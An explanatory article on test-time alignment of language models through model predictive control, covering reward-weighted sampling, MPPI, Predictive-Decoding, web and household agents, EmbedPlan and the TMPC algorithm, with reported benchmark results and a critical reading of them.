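# Test-time alignment through model predictive control over generated text

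## Text generation seen as a control problem

Test-time alignment means changing what a language model outputs while it runs, without changing its weights, the numbers set during training. Model predictive control (MPC) is an engineering method for running industrial plants and vehicles. A controller predicts the effects of its possible actions over a limited stretch of time, finds the best plan for that stretch, carries out the first part, and then plans again from the system's new state. Since 2024, several research groups have applied MPC to test-time alignment. They treat an unfinished text much as an engineer treats a furnace or a car, choosing each input to move it towards a goal, such as a faithful translation or a program that passes its tests.

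### How a language model produces text

A language model generates text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. For each position, it computes a long vector of numbers, its last hidden state, from all the text so far. A final layer turns this vector into one score per token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of all the exponentials. The software draws a token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again for the next position. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens.

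This procedure does not look ahead. A likely next phrase can still lead into a paragraph with no good ending, and ordinary sampling cannot go back. A likely response is also not necessarily a good one. To judge quality, developers use a reward model, a second trained model that takes a prompt x and a response y and returns a single number r(x, y). They usually train it on pairs of responses that people have compared, so that the preferred response gets the higher number.

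Such judgements are commonly used to train the model further. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) adjusts the language model's weights until its responses tend to score well, and direct preference optimization (DPO) trains directly on the comparisons. Both need another round of training whenever the preferences or the task change, so *Test-Time Alignment for Large Language Models via Textual Model Predictive Control* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) leaves the weights frozen and works on the output instead. *Test-time reward-guided alignment of language models by importance sampling on pre-logit space* (Kanai, Yoshida and colleagues, 2025) is also motivated by the computation that fine-tuning requires. With a frozen model, a developer can change the preference by changing the scorer. However, a test-time method has to generate and score extra text for every response, whereas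 training requires a lot of computation only once.

### State, action, transition

Wang and colleagues model text generation as a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical description of making decisions in sequence. The state sₜ is the prompt together with all the text generated before step t, and the action aₜ is the next piece of text. The transition is the rule that gives the next state from the current state and the action, and here it simply appends the new piece. If the state is "The cat sat" and the action is "on the mat", the next state is always "The cat sat on the mat". In symbols, P(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ) = 1, where sₜ₊₁ is sₜ with aₜ appended. The language model's randomness affects which action it proposes, but not which state follows once a planner has picked an action.

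A reward function R(s, a) gives a number to each step, and the aim is to find the sequence of T actions with the largest total:

maximise R(s₀, a₀) + R(s₁, a₁) + … + R(sₜ, aₜ) + …, up to the last step.

Textbook problems of this kind maximise an expected total reward, because the same actions can lead to different outcomes. Wang and colleagues don't need an expectation, because a given sequence of actions always produces the same text and the same total. Exact maximisation is still infeasible, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷⁰ different strings of a hundred tokens.

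The formulation deliberately leaves the length of a step open. A step can be a token, a segment such as a sentence, or the entire response. Short steps mean fewer options at each decision but so many decisions that it becomes hard to tell which early choice led to a good or bad ending. Wang and colleagues call this the *curse of horizon*. If a step is the whole response, there is only one decision, but the options include every possible response, a problem they call the *curse of dimensionality*. When the reward model scores only finished responses, the reward is zero at every step except the last, so a planner that stops before the end needs some way to score unfinished text.

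### Best-of-N, guided decoding and iterative refinement

Best-of-N is the simplest way to use a reward model at run time. The system samples N complete responses independently, scores them all, and returns the one with the highest score. It needs only samples from the language model, and it is a baseline that is hard to beat. Its weakness is that later samples use nothing learned from earlier ones. If one response in a hundred is of the wanted kind, the chance of getting at least one is about 15 percent with 16 samples and about 63 percent with 100.

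Guided decoding applies the score during generation. In a simple version, the language model supplies its most likely next tokens, a reward model scores the text with each one attached, and the system picks the token with the best combination of probability and score. Wang and colleagues give ARGS, a 2024 method by Khanov and colleagues, as the representative example. Scoring partial text is difficult for a reward model trained to judge whole responses. GenARM, a later method by Xu and colleagues, addresses this with a reward model trained to predict a reward for each next token. Even a sensible per-token score does not solve the problem of horizon, because several hundred token choices must together produce one good response.

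Iterative refinement starts from a complete response and has the language model rewrite it repeatedly based on feedback. In Test-Time Preference Optimization (TPO), by Li and colleagues, the system turns reward scores into written comments on what was good and bad, and the language model revises accordingly. Because each round works on a complete response, the method never has to judge an unfinished sentence. But each round can also change parts that were already right, so a rewrite that repairs the third paragraph may spoil the first.

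MPC is a compromise in which the planner evaluates an action by its consequences over several steps but commits to only a small part of its plan at a time.

### The control loop and its origin in refineries

*A survey of industrial model predictive control technology* (Qin and Badgwell, 2003) describes model predictive control as engineers know it. For example, Shell engineers showed results on a furnace where the controller could change the fuel gas pressure in three burners to hold a stream of material at the right temperature in three places. Such a controller needs a model that predicts how the temperatures will respond to a series of pressure changes, and a horizon, which is the number of time intervals the prediction covers. It also needs an objective, here the squared distance from the desired temperatures plus a penalty on large adjustments, and constraints, such as the highest and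 lowest pressure the burners allow.

At each interval the controller measures the temperatures and computes the series of pressure changes that best meets the objective within the constraints. Then it sends only the first change to the burners. At the next interval it measures again, moves the horizon forward by one interval and solves the whole problem again, even though its previous plan already covered that interval.

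Propoi described a moving-horizon controller in 1963, and Lee and Markus outlined the procedure in a 1967 textbook. Qin and Badgwell credit industry with making it work on real plants, and they date the first application at Shell to 1973. *Origins of Dynamic Matrix Control* (Skogestad and Adams, 2025) attributes that application to one man, Charles Cutler, who had set out the method in a 1969 thesis proposal. Cutler was managing the refinery's catalytic cracking department when its workers went on strike in 1973, and he spent three or four months locked in the plant. He wrote the program then because he needed nobody's permission to test his algorithm. In France, Richalet and colleagues independently developed a similar method and in 1976 published the first account of applications, including a steam generator in a power plant.

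Model predictive control appealed to industry in large part because it could handle constraints. A process unit is often most profitable when run right up against several limits at once, and control theory from the 1960s generally did not deal with limits. Shell's engineers included them explicitly in the optimisation in a version they presented in 1983. The method was routine by the time Qin and Badgwell surveyed it. Their count, which Rawlings reproduces in *MPC*, was 4,542 industrial applications, 1,985 of them in refining.

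### What carries over to text

The model predictive control loop applies to text generation almost unchanged. The system generates several continuations of the current text, called rollouts, up to some horizon. It then scores them, keeps part of the best one, and repeats the process from there. The part it keeps is fixed, so later planning cannot change it. Planners call this committing to the text.

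Building a predictive model of an industrial plant takes weeks of testing, but text generation doesn't require this work. Wang and colleagues point out that MPC in robotics and similar fields typically needs a learned model of the dynamics and a source of plausible actions to try. In text, the dynamics are the appending of words, and the frozen language model is already a good source of plausible words. But every token of every rollout requires another run of the language model, which is much slower than computing a car's equations of motion, so a text planner has to use far fewer rollouts than a vehicle controller.

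The largest difference is the reason for planning again. Cutler's 1969 proposal required feedback to correct for prediction errors and outside disturbances. For example, the feed to a furnace may arrive colder than expected and the model of the furnace may be slightly off, and both show up in the next measurement. Plain text has neither problem, because the effect of adding a word is known exactly and nothing else changes the text between steps. (A user's reply in a conversation or a web page fetched by a program does bring in something unforeseen.) A planner that could examine every continuation to its end would therefore need to plan only once.

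Practical planners examine only a tiny fraction of the possible continuations, often not to the end, and replanning makes up for that. Once the planner has committed to a sentence, all new rollouts start from it, so the same number of samples covers a much smaller set of possibilities. The horizon also moves forward to include text that the earlier plan did not reach. However, replanning cannot correct the scorer's errors. A refinery controller starts each round with a new measurement of the actual temperature, but a text planner uses the same scorer every time, so if the scorer overrates a certain kind of sentence, it will do so again in later rounds.

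A text planner can also undo its past actions, whereas a physical controller cannot change the burner setting it used a minute ago. Until the user has seen a sentence, the system can discard it, so keeping it fixed is the designer's choice. Some text planners keep the entire response open to revision, which requires searching a larger space.

### How far to move from the base model

So far the aim has been the highest total reward, which is a risky thing to want from an imperfect reward model. Somewhere among the 10⁴⁷⁰ strings there may well be gibberish with a splendid score. The usual precaution is to charge a price for moving away from what the base model would have produced. Let P(y | x) be the base model's probability of response y to prompt x, and let π(y | x) be the probability under some adjusted way of generating. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(π ‖ P), measures how far apart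 the two are: it is the average of log(π/P) over responses drawn from π, and it is zero only when they agree completely. The KL-regularised objective, as Kanai and colleagues give it, is to choose π so as to

maximise (average reward under π) − λ · KL(π ‖ P),

where λ is a positive number that sets the price. The solution has a simple form:

π*(y | x) = P(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/λ) / η.

To get π*, each response's base probability is multiplied by the exponential of its reward divided by λ. The result is then divided by η, the sum of these products over all responses, so that the probabilities add up to one. Writing P in terms of π* turns the objective into λ·log η − λ·KL(π ‖ π*). The first term does not depend on π, and the second reaches its maximum of zero when π equals π*, so π* is the best choice.

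Suppose a model has only two possible responses, a dull one with base probability 0.9 and reward 1, and a better one with base probability 0.1 and reward 3. The optimal probability of the better response is about 0.15 with λ = 4, 0.45 with λ = 1, and 0.86 with λ = 0.5. If its base probability were zero, it would stay at zero for any λ, because the optimum multiplies the base probability by a factor that depends on the reward. The optimum therefore only redistributes probability among responses the frozen model could already produce.

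Sampling directly from π* is impossible in practice because η is a sum over every possible response, so methods approximate π*. Best-of-N is one such approximation. Kanai and colleagues cite a proof by Yang and colleagues that best-of-N optimises this same objective asymptotically.

### Averaging the rollouts: model predictive path integral control

The same exponential appears in model predictive path integral control (MPPI), a sampling-based form of MPC. Williams, Drews and colleagues (2017), in *Information Theoretic Model Predictive Control*, used it to drive a one-fifth-scale car hard around a dirt track for more than 1,700 laps. Their controller holds a plan, which is a sequence of steering and throttle commands for the next few seconds. It makes many copies of the plan, adds random noise to each, and uses a model of the car to simulate where each copy would lead. It then computes the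 total cost of each simulated run and averages the noisy copies into a new plan, giving much more weight to those with low cost. The car executes the first command, and the rest of the plan, shifted forward one step, becomes the starting point for the next round. The controller simulates 1,200 runs of 2.5 seconds each, forty times a second, which requires about 4.8 million queries to the car model per second.

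In terms of reward instead of cost, and leaving aside an extra term for control effort, the weight of rollout i is

exp(Jᵢ/λ) / (exp(J₁/λ) + exp(J₂/λ) + …),

where Jᵢ is the total reward of that rollout. Williams and colleagues derive the weights from the trade-off of the previous section. The ideal distribution over command sequences is again a base distribution multiplied by an exponential of the score, and again nobody can sample from it. So they look for the bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution closest to it. The centre of that distribution is the average command under the ideal one, and weighted samples give an estimate of this average. Other derivations exist, and *MPPI-Generic* (2024), the description of a software library for the method, notes that they lead to slightly different update rules.

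Take three rollouts with rewards 1, 2 and 4, whose first commands are to steer 10 degrees left, straight ahead, and 5 degrees right.

| First command | Reward | Weight at λ = 1 | Weight at λ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10° left | 1 | 0.04 | 0.23 |
| straight ahead | 2 | 0.11 | 0.29 |
| 5° right | 4 | 0.84 | 0.48 |

At λ = 1, the best rollout gets most of the weight and the car steers about 3.8 degrees to the right. At λ = 4, the three rollouts' steering angles nearly cancel out and the car steers 0.1 degrees to the right, almost straight ahead. As λ shrinks towards zero, the weighted average approaches the single best rollout, which is the one best-of-N would choose. As λ grows, it approaches a plain average that ignores the rewards.

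Only the differences between rewards matter, so adding 100 to all three would leave the table unchanged. Multiplying all three by 4 would turn the λ = 4 column into the λ = 1 column. The effect of λ therefore depends on the scale of the scorer, and a setting that works with one reward model may give the reward far too little or too much weight with another.

MPPI suits text particularly because it doesn't need gradients, which describe how a small change in the action would change the score. Williams and colleagues valued this because the penalty for leaving the track jumps at the edge. Scores for text also jump, since a program either passes a test or fails it.

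Averaging good plans is known to produce bad ones in some cases. If a car can pass a tree on the left or on the right, the average of the two plans runs into the tree. Kanai and colleagues mention extensions of MPPI for cases with several separate good regions, but they use the simple bell-shaped version. Words can't be averaged at all, since there is no word halfway between "left" and "right". Text planners handle this in different ways. Predictive-Decoding, a planner from 2024, looks a few steps ahead and commits to one step. Textual Model Predictive Control (TMPC), the method of Wang and colleagues, collects high-scoring pieces of its rollouts and uses them to guide the next rewrite. AISP, the method of Kanai and colleagues, still averages, but it averages the noise added to the model's last hidden state, which consists of numbers.

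## Looking a few steps ahead and committing to one

Suppose a language model is writing a product description that has to stay under a word limit, and it can continue in two ways. Step A has probability 0.6, but only 10 percent of the texts that start with A stay under the limit. Step B has probability 0.4, and 90 percent of the texts that start with B do. A greedy system takes the most probable step, so it takes A and succeeds 10 percent of the time. Ordinary sampling takes A in 60 percent of cases and succeeds 42 percent of the time.

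A planner can improve the choice by multiplying each step's probability by its chance of success. That gives 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06 for A and 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36 for B. Dividing by the sum, 0.42, gives B a probability of about 86 percent. This one choice raises the success rate to about 79 percent, and repeating the procedure at later steps can raise it further.

Nobody knows the success rates in advance, so a planner has to estimate them from rollouts. It also needs enough rollouts for the less probable step to appear at all. The chance that every rollout starts with A is 36 percent with two rollouts and below 2 percent with eight.

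Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Non-Myopic Generation of Language Models for Reasoning and Planning*, built a planner called Predictive-Decoding on this principle. It follows textbook MPC closely, but it scores a rollout by the probability that the language model itself assigns to it, instead of checking whether the rollout satisfies a constraint, as the scorer in the example does. Predictive-Decoding therefore needs no reward model.

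### The planning loop

A step in Predictive-Decoding is a meaningful unit, such as one line of a program or one action in a simulated house. For each step the planner does the following:

1. The language model samples K rollouts from the text so far. Each contains a candidate for the next step and T₀ further steps.
2. The planner takes the probability Pₖ of each rollout and gives the rollout the weight exp(Pₖ/τ), where τ is a positive number that the user sets.
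3. It draws one rollout at random, with chances in proportion to the weights.
4. It commits to the first step of that rollout and returns to the start with the longer text.

Ma and colleagues used eight rollouts in their main experiments, with six steps of foresight for mathematics and code and five for agents. They derive the loop from a formula for the ideal probability of the next step aₜ:

p(aₜ) ∝ P(aₜ | past) · exp(E[P(aₜ, future | past)] / τ).

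The sign ∝ means "proportional to", and E is the average over possible futures. The formula has the same form as the optimum of the KL-regularised objective, with τ in place of λ. The first factor needs no calculation, because sampling from the language model already produces each candidate in proportion to its probability, and the weights supply the second factor. The MPPI car controller uses the same weights, but it averages all the rollouts, while Predictive-Decoding draws one.

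The formula takes the exponential of a candidate's average score, but the loop weights each rollout separately, which amounts to averaging the exponentials. The difference is small when τ is large, but when τ is small, a single very probable continuation can get a step chosen even if the step's other continuations are poor.

In practice τ was usually very small. In one household example, two rollouts score 0.93 and 0.74. At τ = 0.01, the value Ma and colleagues used for that task, the better rollout gets about 190 million times the weight of the other, so the draw almost never picks the worse one. At τ = 1, the better rollout would get only 1.2 times the weight.

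Most of the computation goes into generating K rollouts at every step and discarding nearly all of them. To save some of this work, the planner keeps old rollouts in a pool. If an old rollout began with the steps the planner has since committed to, its remaining steps are still a valid continuation, and the planner can reuse it. A reused rollout extends less far ahead than a new one because its end point is fixed. Reuse still helped at every setting Ma and colleagues tried on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. With eight rollouts per step, Llama-3-8B solved 57.3 percent of the problems with the pool and 49.4 percent without it.

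Committing to one step at a time narrows the options that remain. Ma and colleagues illustrated the benefit with a simulated task in which the goal was to pick a list of numbers with the largest possible sum. Sampling complete lists and keeping the best did much worse as the lists grew longer, while the step-by-step method declined less with the same number of samples. However, the task suits the method because each number adds to the sum independently, so an early choice can never ruin a later one. The advantage also shrank when the sampling distribution already favoured good numbers, which is the situation a well-trained language model is supposed to provide.

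### The myopic gap

A planner of this kind is useful only if ordinary generation misses something. Ma and colleagues measured how often it does with a quantity they call the *myopic gap*:

p* = max P(a₀, …, a_T) − P(a′₀, …, a′_T).

The first term is the probability of the most probable complete solution, and the second is that of the solution the model reaches by taking the most likely option at each step. A gap of zero means that choosing step by step found the most probable solution. Searching every solution is infeasible, so the researchers used the most probable one found by either Predictive-Decoding or beam search, which keeps several of the most probable unfinished texts and extends them in parallel. The true gap is therefore at least as large as the measured one. They called a case myopic if the gap exceeded 0.01.

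With Llama-3-8B, 62.8 percent of cases were myopic on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, and 59.1 percent on MATH, a set of competition problems. The rate was higher among wrong answers than correct ones, at 76.5 versus 57.3 percent on GSM8K and 61.8 versus 52.7 percent on MATH.

These figures concern a solution's likelihood, which is only loosely related to its correctness. On GSM8K, the model answered correctly in 82 percent of the cases without a myopic gap and in 65 percent of those with one. On MATH, the figures were 34 and 27 percent, so about two thirds of the solutions without a myopic gap were still wrong. Part of the association may come from difficulty, since a hard problem makes the model both less certain at each step and more likely to fail.

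Predictive-Decoding sometimes failed by choosing text that was likely but wrong. The prompts for MATH contained worked examples, and language models copy text from the prompt with high confidence. As a result, the planner chose copied text in about 1 percent of its wrong answers on MATH. When asked for the probability of drawing a pair from a deck of cards, it produced a program that simplifies a polynomial, taken from one of the examples. In another case, a program defined a variable as "raymond_jewels", then referred to "raymond_jews" and crashed. The score averages over many tokens, so one bad token barely lowered it.

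### What the planner gained and what it cost

Ma and colleagues tested models released in 2023 and 2024. They estimate computation in floating-point operations (FLOPs), as six times the number of generated tokens times the number of parameters. For a single model, a ratio of FLOPs is therefore just a ratio of tokens. For the mathematics tests, the model wrote short Python programs whose output was the answer. These are the results for Llama-3-8B, in percent correct:

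| Method | Compute relative to one plain answer | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| One plain answer | 1 | 71.3 | 29.7 |
| Self-consistency, 8 samples | 8 | 80.9 | 31.8 |
| Predictive-Decoding | 21 | 78.5 | 34.0 |
| Beam search | 64 | 78.4 | 34.4 |
| Beam search with self-consistency | 64 | 79.5 | 39.4 |
| Predictive-Decoding with self-consistency | 172 | 81.3 | 40.3 |

Self-consistency samples several complete solutions, without any planning, and returns the most common answer. On GSM8K it did better than Predictive-Decoding with less than half the compute. On MATH, Predictive-Decoding did better by about two points. One reason may be that voting works only if the right answer is already the most common one, which is less often true of hard problems. Voting also requires answers that a program can compare, such as numbers, so it can't be used for essays or advice.

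Predictive-Decoding reached about the same accuracy as beam search with a third of the compute. With self-consistency added, it led by about one point on MATH but used more compute than beam search. Predictive-Decoding also improved the accuracy of other models. Llama-3-70B rose from 90.1 to 93.1 percent on GSM8K and from 43.8 to 49.2 percent on MATH, and Mistral-7B rose from 53.4 to 66.7 percent on GSM8K and from 12.7 to 19.5 percent on MATH.

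How much of this comes from looking ahead? Ma and colleagues varied the number of steps of foresight:

| Steps of foresight | GSM8K | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|
| Plain generation | 71.3 | 44.3 |
| 1 | 77.0 | 45.1 |
| 2 | 76.4 | 48.8 |
| 4 | 77.9 | 52.4 |
| 6 | 78.5 | 57.3 |

On GSM8K, looking one step ahead gives 5.7 of the 7.2 points gained, with about a sixth of the computation needed for six steps. Most of the improvement there seems to come from sampling several candidates and preferring the confident ones. On HumanEval, a short horizon gives almost no improvement, and each extension helps. This may be because an early line of a program often looks fine until a later line has to use it.

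The number of rollouts had a less regular effect. On HumanEval, the planner solved 51.2 percent of problems with two rollouts per step, 54.3 with four, 50.6 with six and 57.3 with eight. HumanEval has only 164 problems, so the drop from four rollouts to six amounts to just six fewer problems solved. Differences of a few points in the other tests on this set deserve the same caution.

DeepSeek Coder, a 6.7-billion-parameter model for programming, gave the weakest results. With Predictive-Decoding, its score rose from 45.2 to 47.6 percent on HumanEval but fell from 38.6 to 34.0 percent on MBPP, another set of short programming problems. Ma and colleagues say that this model's more random output makes it hard to sample useful rollouts. They ran it with τ = 1, and because rollout scores lie between 0 and 1, no rollout could have more than about 2.7 times the weight of another. The planner was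 choosing almost at random among its rollouts, so the lookahead probably explains little of the fall.

The same model did much better when Ma and colleagues counted a HumanEval problem as solved if any of ten attempts succeeded. It solved 79.9 percent of the problems with Predictive-Decoding, 66.5 percent with plain sampling and 50.0 percent with beam search. Beam search tends to return ten near-copies of one program, whereas a planner that samples keeps some variety. But each planned attempt used about 26 times the compute of a plain one, and the comparison does not show how many problems plain sampling would have solved with the same compute, or about 260 attempts.

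All these tasks have clear steps and answers that a program can check. Ma and colleagues list this as a limitation and leave free-form writing to future work. The results are evidence about planning as a search method, but they provide little evidence about human preferences. Studying those would require a different scorer. The formula allows any other score to replace the model's own probability, and the researchers used a reward model for mathematics this way in a further experiment.

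### Later tests

In *φ-Decoding*, Xu, Yan and colleagues (2025) ran Predictive-Decoding on newer models as a baseline for their own planner. Two of them had also worked on Predictive-Decoding. On Llama-3.1-8B, it raised the average over six reasoning benchmarks from 44.9 to 57.0 percent, using about 51 times the compute of plain generation.

The plain-generation baseline was probably weak. On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, it scored 58.9 percent, while every other method scored about 80 or more, including methods that do not look ahead in this way. Three such methods, which used a similar or larger amount of compute, averaged about 54 percent over the six benchmarks, about three points below Predictive-Decoding. On Mistral-7B, Predictive-Decoding raised the average from 40.7 to 43.1 percent, less than two of those three methods did, and slightly lowered the scores on MATH-500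 and on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

φ-Decoding changes how the planner judges a step. It scores the *increase* in the model's confidence since the previous step, and it adds a bonus for steps whose rollouts resemble those of other candidates, to guard against a step that is confident and wrong. It also stops looking ahead once 70 percent of the rollouts agree. Its averages were 59.5 percent on Llama and 47.6 on Mistral, with less compute than Predictive-Decoding on both.

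Xu and colleagues also tested their planner without lookahead. On Llama, the average fell by only three points, to 56.6 percent, while compute fell by four fifths. This version nearly matched Predictive-Decoding with less than a fifth of the compute. On Mistral, the average fell by six points, to 41.5 percent. How much lookahead helps thus depends heavily on the model, and the benefit was modest for Llama, the stronger of the two.

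Predictive-Decoding scored poorly when tested on R1-Distill-LLaMA-8B, a small reasoning model trained on long chains of reasoning from DeepSeek-R1. On the 2024 problems of the AIME, an American mathematics competition, the model scored 37.8 percent by itself, 20.0 percent with Predictive-Decoding, and 46.7 percent with φ-Decoding. A score of 20.0 percent is only six of the 30 problems, so the size of the drop is uncertain. A drop would make sense, because models of this type often question an intermediate result and start again, and a planner that selects for confident continuations may suppress those passages.

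*Martingale Foresight Sampling* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) presents another planner in this family and includes the newest test of Predictive-Decoding. Its Predictive-Decoding figures for Llama and Mistral are identical to those of Xu and colleagues, so they add no independent evidence. The new results are for Qwen2.5-3B, whose score Predictive-Decoding raised from 53.6 to 60.0 percent on ReClor, a test of logical reading, and from 77.5 to 78.7 percent on ARC-Challenge. Guided decoding did about equally well on both.

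These later tests also use small models, nearly all from 2024. It is still unclear whether a planner that follows the model's own confidence would help a leading model of 2026, which has already learned to check and revise its reasoning in long passages of text. The result on R1-Distill-LLaMA-8B is a reason to doubt that it would.

### Agents acting in an environment

An agent cannot know the next state before it opens a drawer or clicks a link, because that state depends on what it finds. Its rollouts must therefore include predicted observations as well as actions. Each time the agent replans, it replaces the predicted observation with the real one, just as a refinery's controller replaces its predictions with measurements.

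In one task from AlfWorld, a text-based household simulator, the agent must look at a bowl under a desk lamp. GPT-3.5 without planning goes to a shelf, finds a phone and a credit card, and picks up the phone. The agent can carry only one object, so it can no longer pick up the bowl. With Predictive-Decoding, the same model finishes the task in eight steps. Its first rollout predicts a book and a computer on the first desk, which actually holds a mug, a keychain and some pens. The mistake does no harm because the agent carries out only the first action, going to the desk, and then plans again from what it finds there.

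With Llama-3.1-70B, Ma and colleagues report that the success rate on AlfWorld rose from 19.4 to 44.0 percent, the largest gain in their study, using about 52 times the compute. ReAct, a common method in which the model writes down its reasoning between actions, scored 18.7 percent. The gain was much smaller on a set of planning puzzles such as stacking blocks, from 35.0 to 38.3 percent. Wrong predictions remain a weakness. When the agent is looking for an apple, a rollout may include an apple in a fridge that has none, which makes the plan look better than it is. Ma and colleagues found that most errors in judging plans were optimistic in this way, and that a larger τ reduced the damage.

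A control problem with a known exact solution shows more directly how well a language model plans. In *LLMPC*, Maher (2025) had GPT-4o-mini propose forces to move a weight on a spring to a target position and bring it to rest. In each round, the model proposed one or more three-step plans. A physics formula predicted the motion under each plan, and a cost function penalised the distance from the target, the remaining speed and the force used. The controller then carried out two steps of the lowest-cost plan and asked for new plans. For comparison, a conventional MPC solver computed the best possible plan. With one proposal per round, the cost of the language model's plans was 8.2 times that of the solver's. The ratio fell to 2.9 with five proposals and 1.3 with fifteen, because exact scoring could find a good plan among proposals that were poor individually.

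Maher used the same name for a method tested on two GPT-4o scheduling tasks, planning a trip through several cities and planning a day of meetings with friends. A program checked each proposed schedule and listed the requirements it broke, and the model then wrote a new one. On trips, the success rate rose from 14.5 percent for a single attempt to 44.6 percent after seven rounds. On meetings, it rose from 52.5 percent to 67 percent with nine rounds of three proposals each.

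This is closer to iterative refinement than to MPC, since the system revises a whole schedule each time and carries out none of it between revisions. The comparison also favours the method, because the single attempt had no access to the checker. A fairer baseline for the meetings, which Maher doesn't report, would have been to sample 27 schedules independently and return any that passed.

On the web, an agent that has submitted an order often cannot go back and try another action, so ordinary tree search, which explores by acting and then backtracking, is often impossible. *Is Your LLM Secretly a World Model of the Internet?* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes an agent, WebDreamer, that instead predicts the results of actions in text. A language model proposes several actions, drops the irrelevant ones, and writes a short description of how each remaining action would change the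 page. GPT-4o then rates each predicted outcome several times as complete (1), on track (0.5) or incorrect (0), and the agent averages the ratings. It carries out the action with the highest average, looks at the real page, and repeats the procedure.

On VisualWebArena, a set of test websites that researchers can reset, an agent that simply reacts to each page completed 17.6 percent of tasks, WebDreamer 23.6 percent and tree search 26.2 percent. A task on the shopping site took the reactive agent 88 seconds, WebDreamer 179 and tree search 786. WebDreamer thus gained most of the benefit of tree search in less than a quarter of the time. On real websites, where tree search was not feasible, WebDreamer raised the success rate from 26 to 37 percent in one set of 100 tasks and from 20.2 to 25.0 percent, a gain of five tasks, in another set of 104.

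WebDreamer's performance depended heavily on the quality of its predictions. When an unmodified 7-billion-parameter model wrote them instead of GPT-4o, WebDreamer did slightly worse than the reactive agent on two of the three benchmarks. After training on 3.1 million recorded web interactions, a model of the same size came within two points of GPT-4o on all three. Gu and colleagues also found that looking one action ahead worked best, whereas on HumanEval longer foresight kept helping. A likely reason is that a second predicted page is based on the first and repeats its errors, while a second line of code follows from a first line that is known exactly.

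All these planners generate text to make their predictions. Shlomi, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Textual Planning with Explicit Latent Transitions*, try to avoid this with EmbedPlan, which predicts embeddings instead. An embedding is a vector of numbers that represents a text. A frozen language model produces embeddings of the current state and an action, and a small trained network uses them to predict the embedding of the next state. The system then finds the closest match to that prediction among a set of real states. EmbedPlan only makes predictions, so a separate planner has to score the outcomes and choose what to commit to.

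One prediction takes about 0.17 milliseconds if the embeddings of the states are already in memory, compared with 1.9 seconds to generate the next state through a language model's interface. That allows nearly 6,000 sequential predictions a second. Controlling the dirt-track car required far more, but no planner that writes out its rollouts can make nearly as many.

EmbedPlan's accuracy depends on how familiar the problem is. Shlomi and colleagues tested it on nine classical planning domains, such as moving cars by ferry, and measured how often it ranked the true next state among the top five of 128 candidates. The rate was 99.7 percent for problems seen in training, 54.6 percent for new problems in a familiar domain, and 6.6 percent for a new domain, where random guessing would give 3.9 percent. On ferry problems seen in training, EmbedPlan ranked the true state first 99 percent of the time,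 compared with 44 percent for GPT-5.4, which had not been trained on them. On new ferry problems, EmbedPlan's rate was 12 percent.

EmbedPlan needed the look-up step to predict several steps in a row accurately. When it replaced each prediction with the nearest real state before continuing, it kept 92 to 99 percent of the accuracy it had when given the true state each time. When it fed the raw prediction back in, accuracy on the ferry problems fell from 94 to 68 percent. These sequences were short, averaging 2.2 steps for the ferry, and the look-up works only if the true next state is among the candidates. Shlomi and colleagues have not yet used EmbedPlan inside a search.

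## How Textual Model Predictive Control works

Textual Model Predictive Control (TMPC) keeps high-scoring pieces from anywhere in a rollout and gives them to the language model when it writes the next version. Predictive-Decoding instead commits to the first step of a rollout and discards most of the rest, so it can lose good text, such as an excellent third paragraph in a rollout with a poor opening.

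The method began as a system for translating long passages, which Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) described in *Plan2Align*, first posted in February 2025. A revision extended it to writing long answers to users' questions. The version published under the present name at the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations also writes programs.

### The argument about step size

Wang and colleagues designed TMPC to avoid both the curse of horizon in guided decoding and the curse of dimensionality in iterative refinement.

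Planning over individual tokens makes credit assignment difficult, because it is hard to work out which of many decisions led to a good result. Suppose the final scores of different continuations have a standard deviation of one point, and choosing one token over another changes the average final score by 0.05. A planner would need about 3,200 rollouts for each of the two tokens for the difference to be twice its standard error. If it instead compared two groups of sentences whose average final scores differed by 0.5, it would need only about 32 rollouts for each group.

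Whole responses have the opposite problem. Suppose an answer has ten parts, and the model writes each part well 30 percent of the time, independently of the others. Only about one answer in 170,000 would be good throughout. But an editor who has ten such answers and can take each part from any of them has about a 75 percent chance of finding a good version of every part. In real texts the parts depend on each other, so a good third part may refer to something in a second part that the editor discarded. Still, the example shows why it might help a planner to score and reuse pieces.

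The experimental support for the argument is less direct. In the tests of Plan2Align on long answers, the token-level method ARGS scored below the unmodified model. Repeatedly refining the best whole response did slightly worse than best-of-10, and Plan2Align did better than all of them. This order fits the argument, but the comparison can't isolate the effect of step size because the methods differ in other ways too. ARGS has to score unfinished text with a reward model trained on complete responses, and the whole-response method has no store of good pieces from earlier rounds.

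### The algorithm

TMPC needs a frozen language model, a scorer R, a threshold α and a buffer, which is a list with limited room for high-scoring pieces of text. It works as follows:

1. The language model writes a complete first response. The planner scores it and puts it on a list of candidates.
2. The planner splits the response into segments and scores each one separately.
3. It stores the segments that score above α in the buffer, where better segments replace worse ones.
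4. It takes some segments from the buffer and puts them into a prompt together with the original request. The language model then writes K complete new responses.
5. The planner scores these responses, adds them to the list of candidates, and goes back to step 2 with the new responses.
6. After a set number of rounds, it returns the highest-scoring response on the list.

The selection rule in step 3 is

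S = { s : R(s) > α },

which means that S contains every new segment s whose score exceeds the threshold. The buffer B then changes according to

B ← the C highest-scoring segments in B and S together,

where C is the buffer's capacity. In translation, segments compete only with other translations of the same source sentences. If bⱼ is the stored translation of passage j, a new translation s replaces it only if R(s) is greater than both α and R(bⱼ).

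Wang and colleagues call the stored segments *subgoals*. TMPC finds its subgoals in text that the model has already written, whereas in most kinds of planning the planner sets them in advance. The researchers therefore call step 3 *hindsight subgoal identification*. They call step 4 *subgoal-conditioned re-generation*.

For translation and long answers, the planner runs three rounds with three new responses in each, which makes ten complete responses including the first. For programs, it runs five rounds of three responses. These experiments use Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small language model from 2024.

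The three responses in a round differ because they come from different instructions and because the model samples randomly, as it ordinarily does. For long answers, Wang and colleagues ask for one version that is more concise and clear, one more detailed and informative, and one more balanced and well structured. The car controller in MPPI gets its variety from random noise instead.

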